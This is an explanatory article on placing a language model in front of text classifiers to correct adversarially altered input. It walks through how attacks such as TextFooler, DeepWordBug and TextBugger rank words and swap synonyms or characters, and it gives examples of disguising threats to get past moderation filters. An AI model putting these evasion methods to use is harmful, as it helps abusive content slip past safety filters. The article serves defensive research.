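# Using a language model to correct text before classification as a defence against adversarial wording

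## Adversarial text and the idea of correcting it first

Adversarial examples are texts that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels them, though they still mean the same thing to a human reader. One defence is to have a language model, here called the corrector, edit each incoming text before it is classified. The classifier receives only the edited version, and neither model needs retraining.

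A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, a news classifier picks a topic such as sport or business, and spam and toxicity filters separate acceptable messages from unacceptable ones. Most classifiers compute a score for every label, which serves as a degree of confidence, and return the label with the highest score. Some are neural networks trained for a single task, often by adapting BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Others are general-purpose language models that receive the text and instructions for the task, and answer in words. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) calls these zero-shot classifiers, because they are not trained for the task.

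Changing one word can be enough to fool a classifier. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BERT sentiment classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive but "Spotless performance by the actor" negative. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual case on social media, where a platform flags a hateful post and its author changes a few words to get it past the filter. The author has no reason to change a post that the filter already lets through, so an attack starts only from a text that the classifier gets right.

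Let f be the classifier, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the altered text. The attacker starts from f(x) = y and wants f(x′) ≠ y, with x′ close enough in meaning to x. "Close enough" is harder to define for text than for images, where an attacker can change pixels invisibly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sentences are never indistinguishable. It proposes four constraints in place of invisibility: the altered text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, differ in few characters and arouse no suspicion. Which constraints apply depends on the situation. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, whereas readers of a pirated PDF may not mind visible tampering.

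Attacks also differ in how much text they change at once. Character-level attacks change characters within a word, word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words, and sentence-level attacks rephrase the whole sentence. Chai and colleagues give a sentence-level example in which the threat "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today".

### How a word-level attack works

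TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a four-step word-level attack that many later studies use to test defences. The attacker needs to be able to submit texts to the classifier and see the label and scores, but doesn't need to know anything about the model's internals.

1. Rank the words by importance. The program deletes one word at a time and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Write s(x, y) for the score of label y on text x, and x∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is then I(w) = s(x, y) − s(x∖w, y). If the deletion alone changes the label to some other label z, the program adds the rise in that label's score, s(x∖w, z) − s(x, z), which moves the word up the ranking. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop out, since replacing them would wreck the grammar.
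2. List the K nearest synonyms of the top-ranked word. The program looks them up in a word embedding, a table that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words of similar meaning point in similar directions. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists. Jin and colleagues set K to 50 and require a similarity above 0.7.
3. Filter the candidates. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word. The program also encodes the sentence before and after the swap, again as lists of numbers, and discards any candidate that pushes the similarity of the two below a threshold.
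4. Substitute. If one or more of the remaining candidates flip the label, the program picks the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original, and the attack has succeeded. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most, provided there is a drop, and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking. If the words run out first, the attack has failed.

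The search is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier substitution. This limits the number of queries. A 20-word review takes about 20 queries for the ranking and at most 50 for each word attacked. In one published example, a negative review reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changes "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The classifier's label then changes, though hardly any reader would take the new sentence as praise.

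Two studies that both report using TextFooler may have run slightly different attacks. Many researchers run it through the open-source library TextAttack. According to the library's documentation, Jin and colleagues' paper sets the similarity threshold for synonyms at 0.7, but their released code sets it at 0.5. TextAttack follows the code, and also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The lower threshold gives the attacker more substitutes to try, including ones less similar to the original word.

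The library breaks every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a kind of edit and a search method. DeepWordBug and TextBugger, two character-level attacks from 2018, share TextFooler's goal and general search method. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) describes both as ranking words by importance and then applying character edits to the important ones. *TextBugger* (2018) lists edits such as putting a space inside a word, deleting an inner letter or swapping two neighbouring ones. Attackers can also use look-alike symbols, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

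Misspelling works as an attack because many neural classifiers look words up in a fixed dictionary and assign every word outside it the same "unknown" code, so a misspelt insult and a misspelt greeting get the same code. Newer models split words into fragments instead, and a typo produces an unusual sequence of fragments. Misspellings disrupt human readers far less. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, cites psychological research in which people read words with swapped letters accurately and only a little more slowly.

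Character-level and word-level attacks pose different problems for correction. A character-level attack usually produces a string that isn't in any dictionary, so a spelling checker can at least find it. A word-level attack leaves every word correctly spelt, so any error is in how the words fit together.

### Correcting the text before classifying it

TextFooler picks words for their effect on the classifier's scores, using a synonym table that doesn't account for idiom, so the result often reads oddly. Morris and colleagues show "A grating, emaciated flick" turning into "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". Jin and colleagues list among their own method's errors "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where "testify" replaced "shows". A language model is well suited to removing such wording because it is trained largely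 to predict which words are likely in a given context. When instructed to correct a text, it will tend to replace an unlikely word with a likelier one. With g for the corrector, the defended system returns f(g(x′)) instead of f(x′). The corrector only has to produce wording that the classifier labels correctly, even if it doesn't recover the original word.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use the same trace to detect attacked texts without correcting them. They use a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence, and these swaps resemble those made by a word-level attacker. They also suggest why small repairs might be enough. An attacker who wants to preserve meaning stops as soon as the label flips, so the altered text sits just past the classifier's decision boundary, and disturbing the few altered words may push it back. On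 this view, an ordinary text keeps its label after small edits. If both claims hold, a corrector can help attacked texts a good deal while harming ordinary ones only slightly.

This defence is weak because it relies on adversarial text being odd. "I would love to send you to heaven today" contains no mistake to correct, and an attacker can add a grammar checker to the filters in step 3.

Cleaning up text before processing it is an old practice. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that many industrial systems already run a spelling corrector first, but argues that this does not fully solve the problem. There is no single agreed standard to correct towards ("labor" and "labour" are both right), and normalising a text can remove dialect that carries useful information. A language model can change much more of a text than a spelling checker, so it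 can also remove more of that information.

How much the language model changes the text depends on the instruction. Few researchers have tested a plain request to correct the grammar. More often they ask the model to paraphrase the text, which lets it reword everything, or to purify it, the research term for removing an adversarial change from an input before classification. A result for one instruction may not hold for another, and results also depend on how designers word the prompt and connect the language model to the classifier.

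The approach appeals most to people who use a classifier through an API, an interface for sending text to a provider's server and receiving a label in return. The standard alternative is adversarial training, in which developers retrain the classifier on data that includes altered texts with their correct labels. API customers cannot do this because they have no access to the model's weights. Even for those who have access, *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) argues that retraining a large model is expensive and that there are far too many possible alterations to cover. A 20-word text with 50 possible substitutes for each word has more than 10³⁴ variants, so the training data can include only a tiny sample, and the classifier may remain vulnerable to attacks unlike those in the sample.

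A corrector needs no additional training because it uses existing models as they are. It only takes in text and returns text, so a customer can put it in front of a classifier whose workings are secret, and can replace the corrector when a better language model becomes available. However, every text requires an extra model call, whether or not it has been attacked.

API access also limits the attacker. TextFooler needs the classifier's scores, and Sultana and colleagues note that modern language models do not expose the output probabilities that early word-level attacks depend on. This gives only partial protection, because an attacker can prepare texts using another classifier and then try them on the target.

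### Measuring an attack and a defence

Four quantities describe how well a classifier resists attack and how much a corrector helps. The undefended classifier labels C of N test texts correctly before any attack. The attack makes it mislabel S of those C. The corrector then restores the correct label to R of those S texts, but causes the classifier to mislabel B texts that it had still labelled correctly after the attack.

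- Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that the classifier labels correctly, C/N.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. Without a corrector it is (C − S)/N, and with one it is (C − S + R − B)/N.
- Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attack makes the classifier get wrong, S/C.
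- Mitigation rate is the share of successful attacks that fail once the corrector is in place, R/S.

The numbers in the following table are invented. The classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack makes 700 of those labels wrong. Running the corrector on the attacked texts restores 400 of the 700 correct labels but makes 10 other correct labels wrong. Running it on the unattacked texts lowers the number of correct labels from 920 to 900.

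| Measure (invented example) | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920/1,000 = 92.0% | 900/1,000 = 90.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 220/1,000 = 22.0% | 610/1,000 = 61.0% |
| Attack success rate | 700/920 = 76.1% | 310/920 = 33.7% |
| Mitigation rate | n/a | 400/700 = 57.1% |

The mitigation rate is the easiest of these to misread because it leaves out the 10 texts that the corrector broke and the 20 correct labels lost on ordinary text. It also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded before correction. The corrector in the example raises accuracy by 39 percentage points on attacked texts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of incoming texts are attacks.

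Names and denominators vary between papers. Jin and colleagues, for instance, call accuracy under attack "after-attack accuracy", and Lin and colleagues call it "robust accuracy". Chai and colleagues specify that the denominator should include texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, in which case accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). Some evaluations use only successful attacks, so the undefended classifier scores zero and the accuracy after correction equals the mitigation rate. In the example, this is 57.1%, compared with 61.0% on the full test set.

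All of these figures depend on what the attacker knew. In a fixed attack, the attacker prepares text against the undefended classifier, and only afterwards does the text pass through the corrector, as in the invented example. This test is easy to run, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) judges tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of it. Here, the attacker would search for a wording that still fools f after g has edited it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) stresses that such attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to the particular defence.

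## How a language model is placed in front of a classifier

An incoming text x′ has no label showing whether it has been tampered with. The system puts it into a prompt with an instruction, the language model returns an edited version g(x′), and the classifier labels g(x′). A platform can then discard g(x′) and publish the author's own wording.

The prompt has to specify the form of the reply as well as how to edit the text. If the language model opens with "Here is the corrected text", the classifier will treat that remark as part of the text. Lin and colleagues therefore tell the model to output only the new sentence. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) ask for JSON, a structured format from which a program can extract the sentence.

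The defence succeeds on a text when f(g(x′)) = y, even if g(x′) differs from x. Moraffah and colleagues give the example of a news item about a phishing scam, in which TextFooler turned "fraud squad chief" into "deception battalion massa" and the classifier's label changed from science to world news. GPT-3.5 rewrote the item as a warning about a scam "targeting their deception battalion massa". The nonsense phrase survived, but the classifier went back to science with a score of 0.994. (The prompt had also given GPT-3.5 the correct label, a flaw discussed below.)

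A corrector can restore most of the corrupted words and still fail to restore accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a repair program replaced each suspicious word with the most common dictionary word within two character edits. It restored 67% of the corrupted words, but accuracy did not recover significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and task. These were reasoning tasks, but a classifier's label can also depend on a single word that the repair got wrong.

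### From spelling checkers to instructed language models

Spelling checkers were used for this before language models. In 2018, *TextBugger* ran one over its own attack texts, and it corrected less than 10% of the whole-word replacements. Later systems, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) surveys, also used the surrounding words to guide the correction.

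Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, instead used a word-recognition model, a small neural network that reads a sentence of possibly misspelt words and predicts the intended word at each position. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters does not change the input. They trained the recogniser separately from the classifier, so it could serve several classifiers and learn from unlabelled text.

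The correction model had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so the researchers compared three ways of handling words it did not recognise. In this test, an attacker who could change one character per film review cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%.

| Treatment of an unrecognised word | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
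| Pass it on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Ask a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace it with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

Replacing unrecognised words with "a" got the most words wrong but protected the classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with what they call sensitivity. They run n misspelt versions of a sentence through the recogniser and count the results, u, that the classifier would read as distinct. Sensitivity is the average of u/n over many sentences. An attacker who can try misspellings until one works has fewer options when many of them lead to the same output. A good corrector should therefore make few mistakes and also give the same result for many different alterations.

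Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, found that this recogniser and a standard spelling checker both did poorly on harder alterations, such as phonetic spellings, look-alike symbols and missing spaces. Their own corrector needed no training on attacks. For each damaged string it estimates how likely each dictionary word is, given the number of character edits between them. BERT then estimates how well each word fits the context, and the program multiplies the two:

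P(word | string, context) ∝ P(word | string) × P(word | context)

The system repeats this across the sentence, so better guesses for some words provide better context for guessing the rest. Finally, GPT, an early OpenAI language model, helps choose between candidate versions of the whole sentence. Keller and colleagues measured how well the system restored sentences, so their results do not show how many misclassifications it would prevent.

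Grammatical error correction models correct more than spelling. *Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) defines their task as turning ungrammatical text into grammatical text without changing its meaning. Some models generate a new sentence, while others predict edits to the old one. The main gap in spelling and grammar correction is word substitution that leaves no errors. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) argue in *TREATED* that these methods can deal only with attacks that leave errors, and so miss word substitution. This is too sweeping, since clumsy substitutions often break the grammar.

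One way to defend a classifier is to train another model to rewrite attacked texts before they are classified. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) did this in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, leaving the classifier unchanged. With general-purpose language models, even this training is now optional, because a developer can describe the desired edit in a sentence or two.

### Choosing the instruction

The following two instructions are illustrations, not prompts from a published test.

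- Grammar only: "Correct the spelling and grammar of this text. Change nothing else. Return only the corrected text."
- Paraphrase: "Rewrite this text in your own words, keeping its meaning. Return only the rewritten text."

In one example, the altered form of "A grating, emaciated flick" is "A grates, lanky flick". The grammar-only instruction might produce "A grating, lanky flick", correcting "grates" but leaving "lanky" because it is grammatical. Whether the classifier then gives the correct label depends on how much each change contributed to the error. The paraphrase instruction might produce "An irritating, skeletal film", which restores the sense of both words. It might just as easily produce "A lean, abrasive film", which some readers would take as praise.

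Grammar-only correction should do little damage to ordinary text, but many attacks introduce no grammatical errors for it to correct. The review that TextFooler altered to read "engineered circumstances" is grammatical. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), an automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of texts from word-level attacks, and human readers reported new errors in 40.6%. A language model may find more errors than the checker did, but even the human readers reported no new ones in most of these texts.

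Paraphrasing can replace a suspicious word whether or not it is an error. It also rewrites harmless parts of the text, and any change can lose a negation, soften an insult or drop a detail that the label depends on. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different paraphrases, which the classifier may label differently. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model to pick the most likely word each time.

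A minimal-edit instruction falls between these two. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) includes one that gives the model the role of a "linguistic validator". The prompt instructs the model to look for look-alike symbols and reordered characters, and to return the text unchanged if it finds nothing wrong. It also includes an example of a damaged title and abstract with the repaired version. This suits character-level attacks, but the model would probably leave a fluent synonym in place because the prompt describes a different kind of tampering.

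Lin and colleagues warn the model more generally that some sentences may have been attacked, and tell it to leave natural sentences as they are. The warning may help the model remove things that are not errors in the usual sense, such as a sad face at the end of a favourable review, but it may also lead the model to find tampering in an unusual but genuine sentence. Under the six accompanying rules, the model should change as few characters as possible but may replace or reorder words where necessary, so a test of their prompt is a test of something between grammar correction and free paraphrase.

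A language model can write the correcting prompt for the developer. In *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), which covers arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, a model writes the prompt from examples of inputs and outputs. This saves work, but the prompt may work only on the kinds of damage in the examples.

### What the corrector may know

Many prompts don't mention the classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a film review. Lin and colleagues describe the task in the prompt, which can help the model keep the words that matter and, for tasks that compare two sentences, explains how the two are related. The drawback is that the model may first decide on a label and then write a sentence to match. If it misreads an ambiguous review as negative, it may remove the ambiguity, and the classifier will repeat the mistake. Because the corrector is then doing the classifier's job, a fair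 test would also measure how well the same model labels the texts directly.

Telling the corrector the correct label would defeat the purpose of the system, which is to find that label. A platform that already had the label could return it without running either model. A corrector that received the label could ignore the incoming text and write "This film is wonderful" for every positive review. The classifier would label almost all of these sentences correctly, but the test would measure only how well a language model writes text to match a given label.

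The main prompt used by Moraffah and colleagues could not be deployed as a defence, because it includes the correct label. It tells the language model to act as a teacher marking a quiz and gives it the altered sentence, the classifier's wrong label and the correct one. It then asks for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will label correctly. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, accuracy under attack was 81.3% with this prompt and 52.7% with a plain request to paraphrase, which could be deployed.

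Moraffah and colleagues also report 78% for a version without the instruction to aim for the correct label, and take this as evidence that the method works when that label is unknown. But the prompt still identifies the wrong label. With only two labels, if "positive" is wrong, the answer must be "negative". With four topics, it rules out one. A deployed corrector would not have this information, because nobody would have told it that the classifier was wrong.

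### Passes, models and which texts to correct

A second pass can correct what the first one missed. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the attacker adds ":(" to the end of "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", and the first pass leaves it there. A follow-up prompt states that harmful content remains and describes what to look for, and the model then removes the symbol. To write that description, the defender must already have seen the attack. Repeating a general instruction avoids this requirement, but each pass requires another call to the model and moves the text further from what its author wrote.

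The corrector and the classifier can be the same language model with two different prompts. This is simpler to run than two models, and a model that labels a text wrongly may still correct its wording. But if the model misinterprets an altered word when classifying, it may do the same when correcting. Two different models are less likely to share a weakness, but every text then has to go to two systems, possibly from two providers.

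A defence can correct every text or only suspicious ones. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) repairs only texts that a detector flags as adversarial. It repairs them rather than rejecting them because an attacker could exploit a system that rejects all suspicious texts to deny service to others. Selective correction leaves most ordinary text alone, which addresses the objection in *TREATED* that correcting every input inevitably damages genuine ones. However, any attack the detector misses reaches the classifier uncorrected.

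### Gramformer and TextBlob

Garlapati, Singh and Chalamala (2022), in *A Robust Method to Protect Text Classification Models against Adversarial Attacks*, come closest to using grammar correction itself as the defence. They combine two existing tools, Gramformer for grammar and TextBlob for spelling, in a system that works with any text classifier without retraining it. Neither tool takes free-form instructions, so they tested dedicated correction software rather than a prompted chat model.

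TextBlob, a Python library, corrects spelling with a method from Peter Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*. For a misspelt string w, the method lists the dictionary words c that are at most two edits away, where an edit deletes, inserts or replaces a character or swaps two neighbours. It then chooses the c with the highest value of P(c) × P(w | c), where P(c) is how common the word is and P(w | c) is how likely a person is to type w when they mean c. According to TextBlob's *Tutorial*, the method is about 70% accurate. It can make serious mistakes because it considers each word on its own. In an example from Interactive Brokers, TextBlob corrects "personell" by giving "personal" a score of 0.65 and "personnel" only 0.014.

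Gramformer reads the whole sentence and writes a new one. It uses T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. The version history of prithivida's *grammar_error_correcter_v1* (2021) lists Wikipedia edits and synthetic examples as its training data. Such a model can use context to choose "personnel", correct "nobody help us" to "nobody helped us", and rejoin a word that an attacker has split with a space, which TextBlob would treat as two words.

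The abstract does not give the order of the two steps, which affects the corrections. If TextBlob runs first, Gramformer receives mostly real words, but some of them are wrong corrections. "The personell were rude" might become "The personal were rude", and Gramformer would then have to recover the intended word from a misleading one. If Gramformer runs first, it has the original misspelling and its context. TextBlob then handles any remaining errors, but it could also change a correct, unusual name that Gramformer had left alone.

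Garlapati and colleagues tested the combination against DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which mostly alter characters, and report that it counters both while preserving performance on clean text. They used film reviews from IMDB, news items from AG News and sentences from CoLA, a dataset for classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. CoLA is a strange choice for this defence because an effective grammar corrector turns unacceptable sentences into acceptable ones before the classifier can label them. The same problem would arise with any classifier that looks for errors, such as one that grades essays by language learners.

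## Which changes a corrector can undo

To undo a change, a corrector has to detect it and then work out the original wording from the remaining text. It can usually do both with a typo such as "terrbile", because this isn't a word and its spelling is close to "terrible". After a synonym swap, the only clue is an odd phrase or a verb that no longer agrees with its subject, and a fluent rewrite leaves no such clue. If an attacker inserts "not", the meaning of the text changes, and a corrector that preserves meaning will keep the new one.

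### Misspelt and disguised words

In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) tested how well language models recover damaged words. They damaged 7,911 English words with nine automatic methods of three kinds. Phonetic methods respell a word by its sound. Typo methods add, delete or rearrange characters. Visual methods substitute look-alike symbols, such as a Persian digit for the "v" in "antivaxxers". They told the models that someone had altered the words and asked for the originals, so the test measured word recovery, not grammar correction. In the first experiment, the models saw each word without a surrounding sentence.

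The table shows the percentage of words recovered by people, by the spelling checker GNU Aspell and by five of the models, which received no worked examples. The paper reports the models' scores as differences from the human score; these are converted to percentages here.

| | Phonetic | Typo | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 72.3% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| GNU Aspell | 65.8% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
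| GPT-4 | 69.4% | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 69.9% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 73.5% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| Falcon 40B | 62.7% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.6% | 54.7% | 40.3% |

The proprietary models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2) were close to human readers or better. The open models, Falcon and Llama 2, did much worse on look-alike symbols. Part of this gap may come from software that converts unusual symbols before the text reaches a proprietary model, but outsiders cannot check this. All of these models date from 2023, and current models probably recover more, since larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

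A corrector normally sees the whole text, which should help it recover damaged words. Moffett and Dhingra tested this by damaging one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of academic papers and asking three small open models to correct it, with and without the rest of the abstract. The added context raised the share of words that Llama 2 13B recovered from 53–60% to 73–77%, depending on the type of damage. With context, the three models recovered only 34.5–52.9% of the words they had missed without it, and they got 7–18% of the words they had previously recovered wrong. The prompt identified the damaged word, whereas a deployed corrector would have to find it.

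Studies of how models process typos internally differ on how much context matters. *Word Form Matters* (2025) varied how badly a word was scrambled and how much of the surrounding text was intact. How well the models reconstructed the word's meaning depended mainly on the scrambling, and context had little effect. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that models use both nearby and distant context to fix typos. Moffett and Dhingra's results fall between the two. Context helped, but the words that were harder to recover without it mostly remained harder with it. An attacker can exploit the limits of context by damaging words it doesn't predict, such as the last word of "He is a complete ____", where dozens of insults and several compliments would fit.

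Better word recovery can improve classification. In another of Moffett and Dhingra's experiments, the open model Mistral 7B scored social media comments for hateful, offensive and toxic content. Replacing characters with look-alikes in half of the words lowered its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, from 0.80 to 0.65. A small model called ByT5 then repaired the words that contained unusual symbols, which raised the AUC to 0.77. This defence depended on training ByT5 on visual attacks. When the researchers trained it only on phonetic and typo attacks, it recovered just 22% of visually altered words.

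Recovering the original words doesn't always help, however. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested a repair program that used a dictionary rather than a prompted language model. The program restored about two-thirds of the corrupted words but didn't significantly improve accuracy, and in one of the eight combinations of model and task, accuracy fell significantly. It looked for words that were rare, unexpected or split into unusual fragments, and had a false-repair rate of 22–25%. The researchers argue that a confident but wrong repair does more harm than the typo. Replacing a garbled word with the wrong real word, such as "form" instead of "from", hides the error and can change the meaning.

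Numbers are a special case because a typo in a number usually produces another valid number. When typos were added to arithmetic problems that models had solved, the models got 77% wrong if a typo changed a number and 33% wrong otherwise. A sentiment classifier faces the same problem when a typo changes a film review's score from "8 out of 10" to "3 out of 10". A corrector can detect the change only if the rest of the review contradicts the new score.

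The same researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to repair the text itself, testing it on 100 questions per task. This recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on arithmetic problems. On yes/no questions about a passage, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote content that the questions depended on. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the rewritten prompts presumably often led to no usable answer.

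### Swapped words

To measure how often synonym swaps introduce grammatical errors, Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, on texts before and after two attacks. It found more errors afterwards in 50% of the texts from TextFooler and 32% of those from GeneticAttack, which searches for substitutions with an evolutionary algorithm. The overall figure was 38%. For TextFooler, the figure ranged from 20% to 61% across datasets and was higher for full-length reviews than for single sentences, probably because longer texts need more swaps.

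Many of the errors were ones people rarely make, such as "can't compares", "a grates" and "we can appreciative it". LanguageTool found 328 errors of the "can't compares" type in 3,115 altered texts and 25 in the originals. These errors arise because the synonym tables include other forms of the same word. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 nearest candidates for each word in the kind of table that TextFooler uses. On average, 1.55 were other forms of the original word and only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. Chiang and Lee also found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms, so the true error rates are probably higher than 50% and 32%. A language model told to correct only the grammar should fix most errors of this kind.

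Other swaps are grammatical but use the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee studied 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", so an attacker could change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". A reader or a good corrector can easily guess the intended word.

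Zhu and colleagues argue that poor fit with the context is a better sign of word swaps than rare words or low overall probability. Detectors that look for rare words miss swaps that use common ones, and detectors that measure how unexpected the whole text is to a language model become unreliable when the swaps preserve its meaning. A prompted model can also look for poor fit. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to clean a text and explain its changes, and the explanations mention typos, look-alike symbols and "unusual synonym usage". These explanations can be wrong. One describes "gurl" as a deliberate misspelling, probably meant to get past child safety filters, but the word is also ordinary slang.

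A corrector that looks for words that fit poorly will miss swaps that happen to fit. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changes "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", from a favourable film review, to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A corrector would probably change "motorbike" back to "ride", but it might leave "baffling" and "sappy" because they are natural words for a bad film. The corrected text would then be "a baffling and surprisingly sappy ride", which is better English but still negative.

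Attackers can also avoid grammatical errors with little drop in their success rate. Morris and colleagues built a stricter TextFooler that accepted only very close synonyms and used LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced an error. Its success rate against a BERT classifier of short film reviews was 10.6%, compared with 86.6% for the original attack. Removing the grammar check raised the rate only to 11.6%, so the check accounted for little of the drop. On the other four datasets, removing it changed the success rate by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. A grammar check might reduce the success rate more without the strict limits on meaning, but in these tests most successful attacks could work without introducing grammatical errors.

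One attack that passed all the checks changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The classifier's label went from negative to positive. The new sentence has no grammatical error for a corrector to fix.

### Restoring the label without the words

Rewriting can also restore the correct label when the strange words remain, as in the phishing item from Moraffah and colleagues with its "deception battalion massa". The original item has a headline about an email scam and a sentence about a warning from Wiltshire Police. TextFooler also changed "police chief" in the headline to "gendarmerie chief". GPT-3.5 merged the two, opened with the police warning, and put "phishing" directly before "email scam". It also dropped "gendarmerie", so either the new structure or the missing word could explain why the label returned to science.

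A second version of the attack, which could choose from 50 synonyms per word instead of 12, helps separate these explanations. It left the headline unchanged and replaced only "fraud squad chief", this time with "hoax battalion leiter". GPT-3.5 kept all three new words and reworded the rest, and the classifier again returned to labelling the text as science, with a score of 0.984. The recovery must therefore have come from the rewording of the other text.

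One possible reason, Zhu and colleagues argue, is that fooling a classifier usually takes several substitutions chosen to work together. An attacker tests those substitutions in one exact wording, so they may stop working when the rest of the sentence changes. This would favour paraphrasing over grammar correction, which leaves most of the sentence unchanged. But GPT-3.5's prompt also included the correct label, which may have led it to give "phishing" and "email scam" more prominence. The example shows that a classifier can recover without the original words, but not how often this would happen if the prompt left out the label, as it would have to in real use.

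A rewrite can also restore the label while getting the facts wrong. Another item reported that US consumer prices had fallen as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. The attack changed "consumer prices" to "clients prices" and "reversed" to "quashed", along with several other words, and the classifier switched from business to science. GPT-3.5 restored "consumer prices" but attributed the fall to "a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of the original explanation. The classifier labelled the result as business with a score of 0.999. This error matters only if the system publishes or stores the rewrite as well as using it to choose a label.

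### Fluent rewrites

Summarising earlier research in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) say that spelling and grammar checkers resist character-level and sentence-level attacks, which often break grammatical rules. Sentence-level attacks no longer have to break these rules, because an attacker can ask a language model for a fluent rewrite. Sultana and colleagues designed their attacks to produce this kind of text, which looks natural and stays close to the original meaning.

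A corrector that paraphrases a fluent rewrite may happen to produce a version that the classifier labels correctly, but it cannot tell from the text which words caused the mistake. A threat disguised as "I would love to send you to heaven today" is still disguised in a close paraphrase such as "I'd be delighted to send you to heaven today". The corrector would have to state the threat openly, which means interpreting the text rather than correcting it.

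### When the meaning has changed

If an attacker changes "I would recommend this film" to "I would not recommend this film" and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative, the new label is correct for the new sentence. A corrector that removed "not" would restore the original label, but it would also reverse the meaning of every genuine review containing that sentence, because the input is identical in both cases. The altered sentence is an invalid adversarial example because it no longer means the same thing to a human reader.

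Such examples are common in tests of word-level attacks. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), five of the authors rated how well altered texts preserved the original meaning. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the researchers removed those that changed the meaning too much.

| Attack | Reported success rate | Success rate after human check |
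|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| Faster Alzantot (a variant of GeneticAttack) | 94.3% | 28.8% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% |

BAE did worst because it uses BERT to suggest words that fit a gap in the sentence. Both "like" and "hate" fit in "I ____ this movie". Other attacks make similar mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' examples include "best" becoming "worst" and "little enthusiasm" becoming "much enthusiasm".

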